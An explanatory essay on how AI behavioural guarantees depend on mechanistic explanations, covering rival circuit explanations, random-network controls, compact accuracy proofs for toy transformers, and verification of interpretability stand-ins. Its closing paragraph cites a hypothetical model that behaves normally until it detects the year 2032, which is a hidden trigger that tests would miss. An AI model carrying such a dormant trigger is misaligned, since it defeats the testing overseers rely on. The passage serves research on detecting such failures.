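# Behavioural guarantees for AI systems after their mechanistic explanations are refuted

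## Behavioural guarantees, mechanistic explanations and how one depends on the other

A behavioural guarantee is a justified claim about what an AI system will or will not do over a stated range of conditions. A bank might want one before letting a language model answer customers, and a regulator might want one before approving a system that reads medical scans. Researchers often support such a claim with a mechanistic explanation, an account of which internal parts of the system produce the behaviour and how. Some of these explanations have turned out to be wrong. How much this weakens a guarantee depends on how much of its support came from the explanation.

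These systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The *weights* are the numbers that determine those steps. Training adjusts them automatically, and afterwards they stay fixed. The *activations* are the intermediate results, which change with the input. *Behaviour* is the relation between inputs and outputs, which an observer can record without looking inside the network. Anyone who holds the weights can read every number in the network, but the numbers are not labelled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

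### The four parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee specifies a system, a scope, a property and a strength. Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft replies to customers' e-mails and wants assurance that no draft will contain a full account number. The system is a particular set of weights plus the instructions, settings and filters the bank uses with it. If the bank retrains the model, it has a new system and needs a new guarantee. The scope is the range of inputs and conditions the guarantee covers, such as every English e-mail of up to 2,000 words. The property is that the draft contains no full account number, and the strength is either certainty or a stated probability.

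The claim that the model passed 10,000 tests covers only those 10,000 e-mails. The claim that it will rarely fail in use also covers untested e-mails, so it requires the assumption that the test e-mails are a random sample of what customers will send. Under that assumption, if the model leaks a number on a fraction p of e-mails, the chance that 10,000 tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. After 10,000 clean tests, the bank can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the model leaks on fewer than about 3 e-mails in 10,000. At 100,000 e-mails a day, that still allows about 30 leaks a day. The assumption also fails as soon as a fraudster starts writing e-mails designed to extract numbers. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which a system was tested and those it receives in use.

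The claim "it cannot fail" covers every e-mail in the scope, including the fraudster's. Passed tests cannot establish this unless they cover every possible input. Otherwise, the bank needs a proof or a component that makes the failure impossible by design, such as a filter that deletes any string in the format of an account number. The bank also has to define exactly what counts as a leak, because this filter would miss a number spelled out in words. The bank doesn't need a theory of how the model works to use the filter.

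### What a mechanistic explanation adds

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm that the network carries out, and a "where", the parts of the network that carry it out. For the bank's model, the "where" might be a group of neurons in a middle layer, and the "what" might be that these neurons detect account numbers and stop them from being copied into the draft. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Researchers who study circuits, the sub-networks that they hold responsible for a behaviour, often measure faithfulness more narrowly, by how closely a circuit's outputs match the full model's when the circuit runs alone.

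There are three common ways to test an explanation.

- Ablation switches a part off, to see whether the behaviour disappears with it.
- Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.
- A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property off the activations. Its success shows that the information is present and leaves open whether the model uses it.

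In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) observe that exhaustive testing is usually infeasible because there are too many possible inputs. They argue that knowing a system's functional organisation, meaning how its working parts combine to produce what it does, lets people anticipate its behaviour in untested situations. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classifies an apple as a phone when the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that respond to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

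CLIP provides a good example of a mechanistic explanation that helps predict a failure. Ruling failures out is harder. Knowing one thing that CLIP's neurons do is enough to predict that labels will fool the model, but claiming that nothing will fool it requires an explanation that omits nothing relevant. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis is most needed for claims of this second kind, such as the absence of a capability or safety guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs. They also warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that even a well-tested one does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour. Explanations are therefore least reliable for guarantees of this kind, which depend on them most.

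### How explanations fail

An explanation is refuted only if it misdescribes the model's computation. For example, the neurons in the bank's model might respond to the word "account" and not to account numbers, in which case a number sent without that word passes through. An explanation is disputed if others fit equally well, as when two groups of neurons each suffice to block the number and researchers have described only one. It is incomplete as an account of the behaviour if it correctly describes a part of the model that isn't responsible for that behaviour. The neurons may detect account numbers, for instance, while the drafts omit them because the model writes short replies that quote nothing from the customer's e-mail.

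Méloux and colleagues measured how often rival explanations fit, using networks small enough for a computer to enumerate the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, the logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that agreed with the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched an algorithm's intermediate steps when activations were swapped between runs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In all, the network had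 more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

In toy networks that compute logic functions, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ. The number of explanations fell as networks learned more functions at once, up to about four, which gives some reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks have fewer competing explanations. However, the last few layers of a larger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

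XOR has only four possible inputs, so anyone can run the network on all four and obtain the strongest kind of guarantee about its behaviour without choosing among the 45,000 explanations. Having so many explanations becomes a problem when someone relies on one to make a claim about unchecked inputs, because explanations that agree on every checked input may disagree on the next one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper from the same French research unit, gives a simpler example of how ablation can mislead. An input of 0 or 1 feeds two internal nodes, A and B. Each copies the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node leaves the output correct because the other still carries the signal, so "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all reproduce the behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between A and B, since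 exchanging them leaves the network unchanged. More targeted interventions do help. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 turns the output to 1, which rules out "B alone", and forcing B in the same way rules out "A alone". In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of the fish's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number that would succeed by chance. The paper collects reports of the same kind of result in AI, where researchers apply a method to a network with random weights,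 which has learned nothing, and still obtain a plausible explanation.

The paper proposes using the random network as a control. Researchers run the same method on the trained model and on many randomised copies, and count how often a copy scores at least as well. In one trial they trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews off the activations of BERT, a widely studied language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable from those on the random copies only in the middle layers, because much of that information is already present in the representation of each word before the network processes it. In a small model called Pythia, however, probes for the latitude and longitude of place names clearly beat the randomised versions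 by the final layers. The sentiment finding is true but explains little, because being able to read sentiment off BERT's activations is not by itself evidence that training built a mechanism for it.

More recent work extends the doubt to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite a network's internal activity as a few active features out of many. The method rests on superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real data, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although the reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the data. On real language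 models, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model.

The results show that good scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation built largely from random components scores nearly as well. They do not prove that the features in any given trained autoencoder are false. The constrained autoencoders also still learned something, since the researchers left other parts free to adjust and, in one version, let the random directions change by a limited amount.

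One response is to ask more of an explanation than a good fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at apparently valid but mutually inconsistent mechanisms for the same model. They draw on the philosophy of science for criteria to choose between such rivals. A valid mechanistic explanation, on their account, concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a step-by-step causal chain, and makes predictions that could turn out false. Among valid explanations they give most weight to three virtues:

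- Simplicity, which they measure in several ways, for example by the length of the explanation's description.
- Fruitfulness, or success on data that nobody had when they made the explanation.
- Being hard to vary. They score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small change improves the score.

They single out compact proofs as a promising way to apply several of the virtues at once. A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to prove a minimum for the model's accuracy.

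*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such virtues as legitimate reasons for choosing one explanation over another, but notes that they do not always favour a single explanation, as the network with nodes A and B shows. For someone who needs a guarantee, fruitfulness is probably the most useful of them. An explanation that has correctly predicted behaviour on many new inputs gives some support to claims about further inputs of the same sort, even if an unknown rival would have made the same predictions.

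### What a guarantee loses when its explanation falls

An explanation can play three roles in a guarantee. As a *premise*, it is a step that the argument needs. The bank might reason that the neurons detect every account number and that nothing they detect can reach the draft, so the draft never contains an account number. As *evidence*, the explanation is one support among several, alongside test results and perhaps the output filter. As a *search aid*, it helps someone find a proof that is valid without it. A mathematician might use a guess about the neurons to decide which quantities to calculate from the weights, and a computer might then check each step. If the guess was wrong, the proof may establish less than the mathematician hoped, but it is still valid.

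Whether an explanation serves as evidence or as a premise depends as much on the guarantee as on the explanation. Tests can support a guarantee that the bank's system rarely leaks on ordinary e-mails, so an account of its neurons could be just further evidence. The same account could be a premise of a guarantee that the system never leaks, even under attack, because tests cannot establish that.

Philosophers use the term *defeater* for a finding that removes the support for a claim or shows the claim false. John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes two kinds with an example about swans. A person who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. A black swan is a *rebutting* defeater, because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. In a second case, the person has seen no black swan, but an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white.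 A reliable friend, Simon, then warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning is an *undercutting* defeater. It removes the support that Herbert's report gave his claim, but it gives no reason to think the claim false, since an incompetent ornithologist may still be right by accident. Defeat also comes in degrees, and the philosopher Matthew McGrath counts a reduction in support as defeat, as well as a complete loss.

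Refuting a mechanistic explanation normally has the same effect as Simon's warning. The guarantee is about outputs and the explanation is about internal parts, so discovering that the neurons do something else doesn't show whether account numbers appear in drafts. The model may keep them out in another way. A single draft containing an account number would be a rebutting defeater for "never leaks", whether or not the explanation was correct. Pollock adds that a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it, which matters for guarantees with several supports.

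Probabilities show how much difference the other supports make. The numbers here are illustrative. Let M be the explanation and G the guarantee. An auditor gives M a probability of 0.8 and considers G nearly certain if M is true, so P(M) = 0.8 and P(G given M) = 0.99. The auditor's overall confidence in G is a weighted average:

P(G) = P(M) × P(G given M) + P(not-M) × P(G given not-M)

Suppose independent tests support G so well that the auditor would assign it a probability of 0.95 even if M were false. Confidence in G is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.982, and refuting M lowers it to 0.95. If only M supports G, and the auditor would assign G a probability of just 0.40 if M were false, confidence starts at 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.872 and falls to 0.40 when M is refuted. The table adds a case in which critics dispute M without refuting it, which lowers P(M) to 0.5.

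| Other support for G | P(G given not-M) | Confidence in G at first | M disputed, P(M) = 0.5 | M refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 0.95 | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.95 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.872 | 0.695 | 0.40 |

The figure of 0.40 is what the auditor would have believed all along without the explanation, and does not mean that the refutation counted against G. The two starting figures, 0.982 and 0.872, are also of little help in predicting how differently refutation will affect the guarantees. The loss of confidence equals P(M) × [P(G given M) − P(G given not-M)], and an auditor can estimate it before any refutation by asking how far to trust the guarantee if the explanation were false.

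The calculation assumes that the refutation bears on G only through M, which is sometimes false. The experiment that refutes M may also produce a leaked account number, which would rebut the guarantee too. A problem that is harder to notice arises if the bank's engineers used M to choose their tests. If they believed that the neurons detect account numbers wherever they occur, they may have tested only e-mails that contain the word "account", to which those neurons do respond. The tests would then have missed the e-mails on which the model leaks, and 0.95 would be too high a figure for the support that G retains after M is refuted.

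## Small networks whose behaviour can be proved

A mistaken explanation cannot lead engineers to the wrong tests if the tests cover every possible input. The bank could never test every e-mail its customers might send. But researchers have trained networks on tasks so small that a computer can run through every input. They did this mostly to study how networks compute. Testing such a network on every input gives its exact accuracy. Researchers have also used explanations of these networks to prove a minimum accuracy with far less computation. Several of these explanations later turned out to be wrong or incomplete, so the tasks show what happens to a proved guarantee in that case.

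### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks, each from different random starting weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network is a one-layer transformer; transformers are the type of network behind current language models. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the networks gave the right answer on an average of 99.92% of them.

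A transformer's attention layer gives each position in the input a share of a total of 1, then combines information from the positions in proportion to their shares. These networks output a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is chosen. In Gross and colleagues' explanation, the networks attend more to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4 relative to the others. On the input 10, 20, 30, 31, the 31 therefore gets about 77% of the attention and the 30 gets nearly all the rest, and copying turns these shares into a high score for 31. The margin is smaller on 30, 30, 30, 31, where the three 30s together get about 47%.

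The measurements fit this account closely but not perfectly. The table of attention scores consists almost entirely of one pattern, which rises with the size of the attended number and is about 600 times stronger than the next pattern. Copying is reliable only for numbers from about 7 upwards. This matters little because only 2,401 inputs have all four numbers below 7. When the researchers switched off the part of attention that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The parts of the network that the explanation leaves out are small but not zero, so a proof has to allow for them.

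### Why a wrong explanation cannot make the bound false

Each proof has two parts. One is a computation C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, which people write once, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy:

C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′, for every network M′ of this design

Applying C to a trained network M gives the bound b = C(M), and the inequality guarantees that M's accuracy is at least b. Gross and colleagues state the template more generally, allowing the average of any precisely defined score in place of accuracy and any stated distribution of inputs.

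The inequality holds even for networks that work in a completely different way. For example, the explanation is false of a network that attends most to the smallest number, and C will return a low number for that network, perhaps 0.

In a simplified example, let the network's margin on an input be the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any other answer. Write the margin as s + r, where s is the margin the explanation predicts and r is the exact difference between the true margin and s. Suppose a calculation on the weights shows that r always lies between −2 and 2. On an input with s = 5, the true margin is at least 3, so the network must be right and the input counts towards the bound. A poor explanation leaves a larger remainder, say between −9 and 9. The margin on the same input could then be as low as −4, so the input no longer counts, although the network may still answer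 it correctly. The wrong explanation therefore lowers the bound but does not make it false.

The explanation therefore helps in finding the proof but is not one of its premises. An error in the argument or the program could still undermine the bound, and the proof must also account for rounding in computer arithmetic. None of these risks depends on whether the explanation is true.

Gross and colleagues call their treatment of the remainder a "pessimal ablation". They assume that an unexplained part takes whichever of its possible values most harms the network's accuracy, rather than switching it off. For example, the last of the four numbers has a small direct influence on the scores that bypasses attention. In some of the proofs, they find the worst influence that any last number could have and assume it throughout, instead of calculating the influence separately for every combination of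 last number and largest number. This saves much computation, but it treats the influence as harmful even on inputs where it is harmless.

### What shorter proofs cost

Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion. If one of these networks is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, each with at most three distinct values, it is also right on the original input. The number of cases to check is then proportional to the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power. The explanation further reduces the work, because a proof can assume the least favourable order of the numbers without weakening the guarantee much. This "cubic" proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than the complete run.

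Shorter proofs, which Gross and colleagues call sub-cubic, avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They have to analyse parts of the network separately, even though those parts work together, and assume the worst case for each. The table gives the average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete run | about 2^47 | 0.9992 (exact) |
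| Cubic | about 2^25 | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | about 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | about 2^21 | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude limit on the direct influence of the last number | about 2^21 | 0.0000034 |

The cubic proof leaves nearly 800,000 inputs unaccounted for, although the average network fails on only about 13,000. The last proof in the table is valid but vacuous, since it accounts for fewer than 60 inputs.

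The averaging step shows how much can depend on a detail of the proof. Suppose a margin is the sum of two quantities, f and g, which both depend on the same number y. When y = 0, f is 0 and g is about 10. When y = 1, f is 10 and g is about 0. In both cases, g can vary by 1 in either direction for other reasons, so the sum is never below 9. A proof that minimises f and g separately takes f from the first case and g from the second, and shows only that the sum is at least −1. If the proof first moves the average of g for each y over to f, then f becomes 10 in both cases and what remains of g is never below −1, which proves that the sum is at least 9. On the real networks, this step raised the proved accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702. The researchers knew where to use it because the explanation identified which parts of the network hardly vary.

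More faithful explanations also gave better bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be higher for networks where this pattern was more dominant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value compact proofs partly because the length of the proof and the height of the bound together measure how simple and accurate the explanation is.

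Small errors become a problem when they pass through several parts of a network. The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices, and replacing that product with its strongest pattern causes only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying, which would have saved more work. Each simplification introduced a small error. When they assumed that these errors combined in the worst way, the possible error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

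If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel and their total is typically about 0.3. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10. A proof that doesn't show why the errors cancel has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors cancel in a neural network. If so, better explanations of the main mechanism will not be enough to tighten the bounds.

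### Three explanations of the same networks

Gross and colleagues worked from one explanation. On another small task, three teams have explained the same kind of network in three ways.

The network receives two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out one and then the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, counting the one that leaves every object in place, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Combining two permutations always gives another permutation, and every permutation can be undone. Mathematicians call a set with a rule of combination like this a *group*.

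Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use what mathematicians call representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The simplest useful one assigns the number 1 to permutations that consist of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Another assigns each permutation a matrix with four rows and four columns. In the proposed algorithm, the network:

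1. looks up the matrices for the two permutations a and b;
2. multiplies them, which gives the matrix of the right answer;
3. multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes each candidate answer c, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

The sum in the last step is highest when c is the right answer, because the two matrices then cancel. Chughtai and colleagues found that such sums, for only the two representations above, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in a network's scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the network's loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by 70%. The idea also covered earlier work on addition with remainders, which is another group operation.

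In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave the fifth book where it is. Combining each of its members with the same permutation gives a *coset*, such as the 24 permutations that move the fifth book to first place. On their account, the network works out which cosets the answer belongs to and needs no matrix multiplication.

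A neuron can test for one of these cosets by adding two numbers. The combined permutation moves the fifth book to first place if the first permutation moves that book to some place and the second moves whatever is in that place to the front. For the first permutation, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where the fifth book goes. For the second, it receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place supplies the new first book. The numbers add to zero exactly when the places match, so a nonzero sum rules out all 24 answers that put the fifth book first. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of book and place, are enough to identify the answer.

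The neurons also apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. One neuron therefore misses half of the mismatches, and the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which detects both kinds of mismatch at once. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which they say the representation account does not predict. Across 228 networks that combined permutations of five or six objects, more than 99.2% of the neurons had values that clustered by coset. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects.

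They also found no sign that the networks store or multiply the matrices, apart from the simple case of 1 and −1, and they argued that most of the evidence for representations fits cosets equally well. For instance, the diagonal sums that Chughtai and colleagues found in the scores also appear if the network only counts how many cosets a candidate shares with the right answer.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. The representation account treated the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account did not show that mismatches give sums clearly different from zero, and it gave only loose bounds on each neuron's effect on the scores.

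Wu and colleagues proposed that each network contains a small set of directions that the representation matrices only rearrange. For permutations of five books, one such set has five evenly spaced directions in a four-dimensional space, and the matrix for a permutation rearranges them exactly as the permutation rearranges the books. A neuron tied to one of these directions therefore follows the representation, because the matrices move the direction. It also follows cosets, because all permutations that send one given direction to another form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron has both properties that the earlier teams found if and only if it has this structure.

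### Turning the explanations into proofs

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by trying to prove accuracy with them. They wrote a program called a verifier, which receives the network's weights together with a description of the explanation. For their own account, it proceeds in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to construct an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
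3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

The real network must be right on every input that the verifier counts. The calculation is fast because the idealised network has a strong symmetry. Changing its inputs only rearranges its scores among the possible answers, so its margin is the same on all 14,400 inputs and the verifier needs to run it only once. The verifier does not assume that the description is correct, because then someone could get a false bound by submitting a "description" that only stated a high accuracy.

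On 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the verifier took an average of 0.61 seconds, compared with 2.01 seconds for running all the inputs. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and proved nothing for most of the others. The average bound across all 100 was 51%, although running all the inputs showed an average accuracy of 100%. Many of the failures occurred because the network's weights departed from the explanation, which the researchers found by inspection in 38 networks. Without those 38, the average bound was 82.3%.

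The earlier explanations did worse. The verifier that Wu and colleagues built from the coset account returned 0% in every experiment. They could not get a useful bound from the representation account either, because it does not specify how ReLU carries out the multiplication.

A bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the bound also depends on how the informal explanation is translated into a calculation. Wu and colleagues concede that their coset verifier may have assumed a worse case than it needed to. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing those interventions is therefore not strong evidence for the coset account.

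It is unclear whether the earlier explanations have been refuted. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the coset work as refuting the claim that networks use the representation algorithm for every group. But all of the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the properties that both earlier teams reported, so the two accounts seem incomplete rather than false, at least as descriptions of single neurons. There is still no direct evidence that the networks multiply representation matrices.

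The dispute continued in 2026, when one researcher trained small transformers on two groups of 104 elements. The groups' representation matrices have the same diagonal sums, but one group has 53 subgroups of two elements and the other has one. In 105 pairs of successful training runs, probes could often identify the answer's coset from the activations, but no better than the representations the networks already used would allow. This is evidence against cosets as a separate mechanism, but it does not show that the networks multiply matrices. The one measurement that differed between the groups did so in the opposite direction to the researcher's prediction.

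As with the XOR network, a complete run gives the same accuracy whichever of the three explanations is right.

### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute concerns addition on a clock face, where three hours after 10 is 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer places numbers on a circle and adds their angles, as a clock hand does. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on the equivalent of a clock with 59 hours and concluded that some use another method.

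On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies on the line from the centre to 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. A network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line, or the narrow slice around it, that contains the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues named the method after a pizza because of these slices. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, though the sums differ. Networks make up for this by using several circles on which the numbers appear in different orders. When the researchers reduced one such network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it reached 91.4%.

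With the pizza method, the right answer's score falls as the two inputs move apart on the circle, because their midpoint approaches the centre. The distance makes no difference with the clock method. Zhong and colleagues tested a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. After they isolated a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. A network with ordinary, adjustable attention showed the pattern they expected from the clock method.

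Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) that the clock and pizza methods are the same. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle, and looked at each group as a whole before the ReLU step. In both networks, the groups traced out the same filled disc, the shape that the pizza method predicts. A statistical comparison across 703 trained networks gave nearly indistinguishable results for the two designs. They concluded that the clock representation, as Zhong and colleagues had described it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

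McCracken and colleagues describe the common method as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that a number between 0 and 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because 7 × 13 = 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Since 59 is prime, arithmetic modulo 59 can't be split into smaller moduli like this. Each neuron instead responds to a range of neighbouring answers on some circle, and the ranges from several circles have only the right answer in common. Cosets are the special case in which the ranges are exact, which connects this account with Stander and colleagues' account of permutations.

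Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that first-layer neurons have the form expected under the pizza explanation, and that clock-type interactions emerge in later layers. If their analysis is right, the clock explanation is wrong about what leaves the attention step, but part of it still holds for later layers. Their mathematical result assumes that first-layer neurons follow simple wave patterns. They support this assumption with measurements but do not prove it for every network.

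The pizza networks also have a compact proof, though it covers only part of the computation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that earlier work had established what the middle part of the network does by running it on every input, without explaining how it does it. This part consists of hundreds of neurons that apply ReLU and then add up their results. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve:

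∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, c is a candidate answer and k sets the order of the numbers on the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron corresponds to a thin rectangle under the curve. The weights give each neuron a value of φ, and these values determine the positions of the rectangles. Adding up the neurons' results approximates the total area.

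The error of such an approximation depends on how far apart the rectangles are and how steep the curve can be, and a computer can calculate a limit on both without running any inputs. The amount of computation grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, whereas a complete run passes every pair of numbers through every neuron. The resulting bound was non-vacuous, meaning the guaranteed error was smaller than the quantity being approximated. The later argument that pizza and clock are the same method does not loosen the bound, because the bound comes from the weights.

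A complete run avoids this dispute too, since a clock with 59 hours has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers.

### Why the method has not reached large models

A complete run establishes the accuracy of one set of weights and lists every failure. Distribution shift is not a concern, because these networks cannot receive an input that the run did not cover. A network trained on numbers from 0 to 63, for example, has no representation of 64. The whole run must be repeated after any retraining, whereas the proofs require repeating only the computation C, because their mathematical argument covers every network of the same design.

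Checking every input isn't feasible for much larger tasks, because the number of possible inputs grows too fast. Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because that was the longest length they could feasibly check in full. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10^47 possible inputs of ten items. Even if a computer could run them all, someone would have to define the right output for each. In the small tasks, arithmetic determines the right output, which is the largest number or the combined permutation.

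Compact proofs are meant to avoid the first of these problems, but people have had to work out a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the work. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers of a network with one shared set of features. In principle, a general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network on which researchers trained it. The procedure works forward through the layers and keeps track of how far the crosscoder's description may have drifted from the real activations:

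error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in that layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Under the formula, worst-case errors can grow quickly. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.01, the total is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty.

The researchers tried this on a small language model that writes children's stories, with 33 million weights. They obtained non-vacuous bounds within single layers of one type, but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron at once, while the proof accounts for only the strongest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature's share of the total influence on a neuron averaged 30%. By penalising such overlaps during training, the researchers raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the crosscoder's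 description, or to 80% with a 20% increase in its error. This makes the bounds somewhat tighter, but the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

Others have applied formal proof to the explanation itself. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders and similar components that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. They recorded the activations that a sentence and its variants with synonyms produced at each layer, and used verification software to prove a limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the original anywhere in the region around those activations. On GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they proved limits for every layer, but these were much looser in later layers. Deliberate searches for bad cases also found larger differences there, so the looser limits reflect a real loss of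 faithfulness and not just a weakness of the software.

These guarantees are about an explanation and do not establish what the model will output. Each holds only for one layer, near one sentence. Ladner and Althoff had to construct a separate region at each layer because the verification software cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. Training the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2, so the stand-ins themselves can be improved.

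The main obstacle in most of this work is that errors accumulate from layer to layer, and a proof has to assume they combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead, which would give up certainty but might tell us something useful about larger networks.

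## Estimating rare failures from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety theory group, has built its research programme on uncertain estimates of this kind. Its researchers want to analyse a model's weights to estimate how often it fails catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to appear in tests. In an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests that resemble earlier years would never trigger the failure, but the weights must already contain the mechanism that detects the date.

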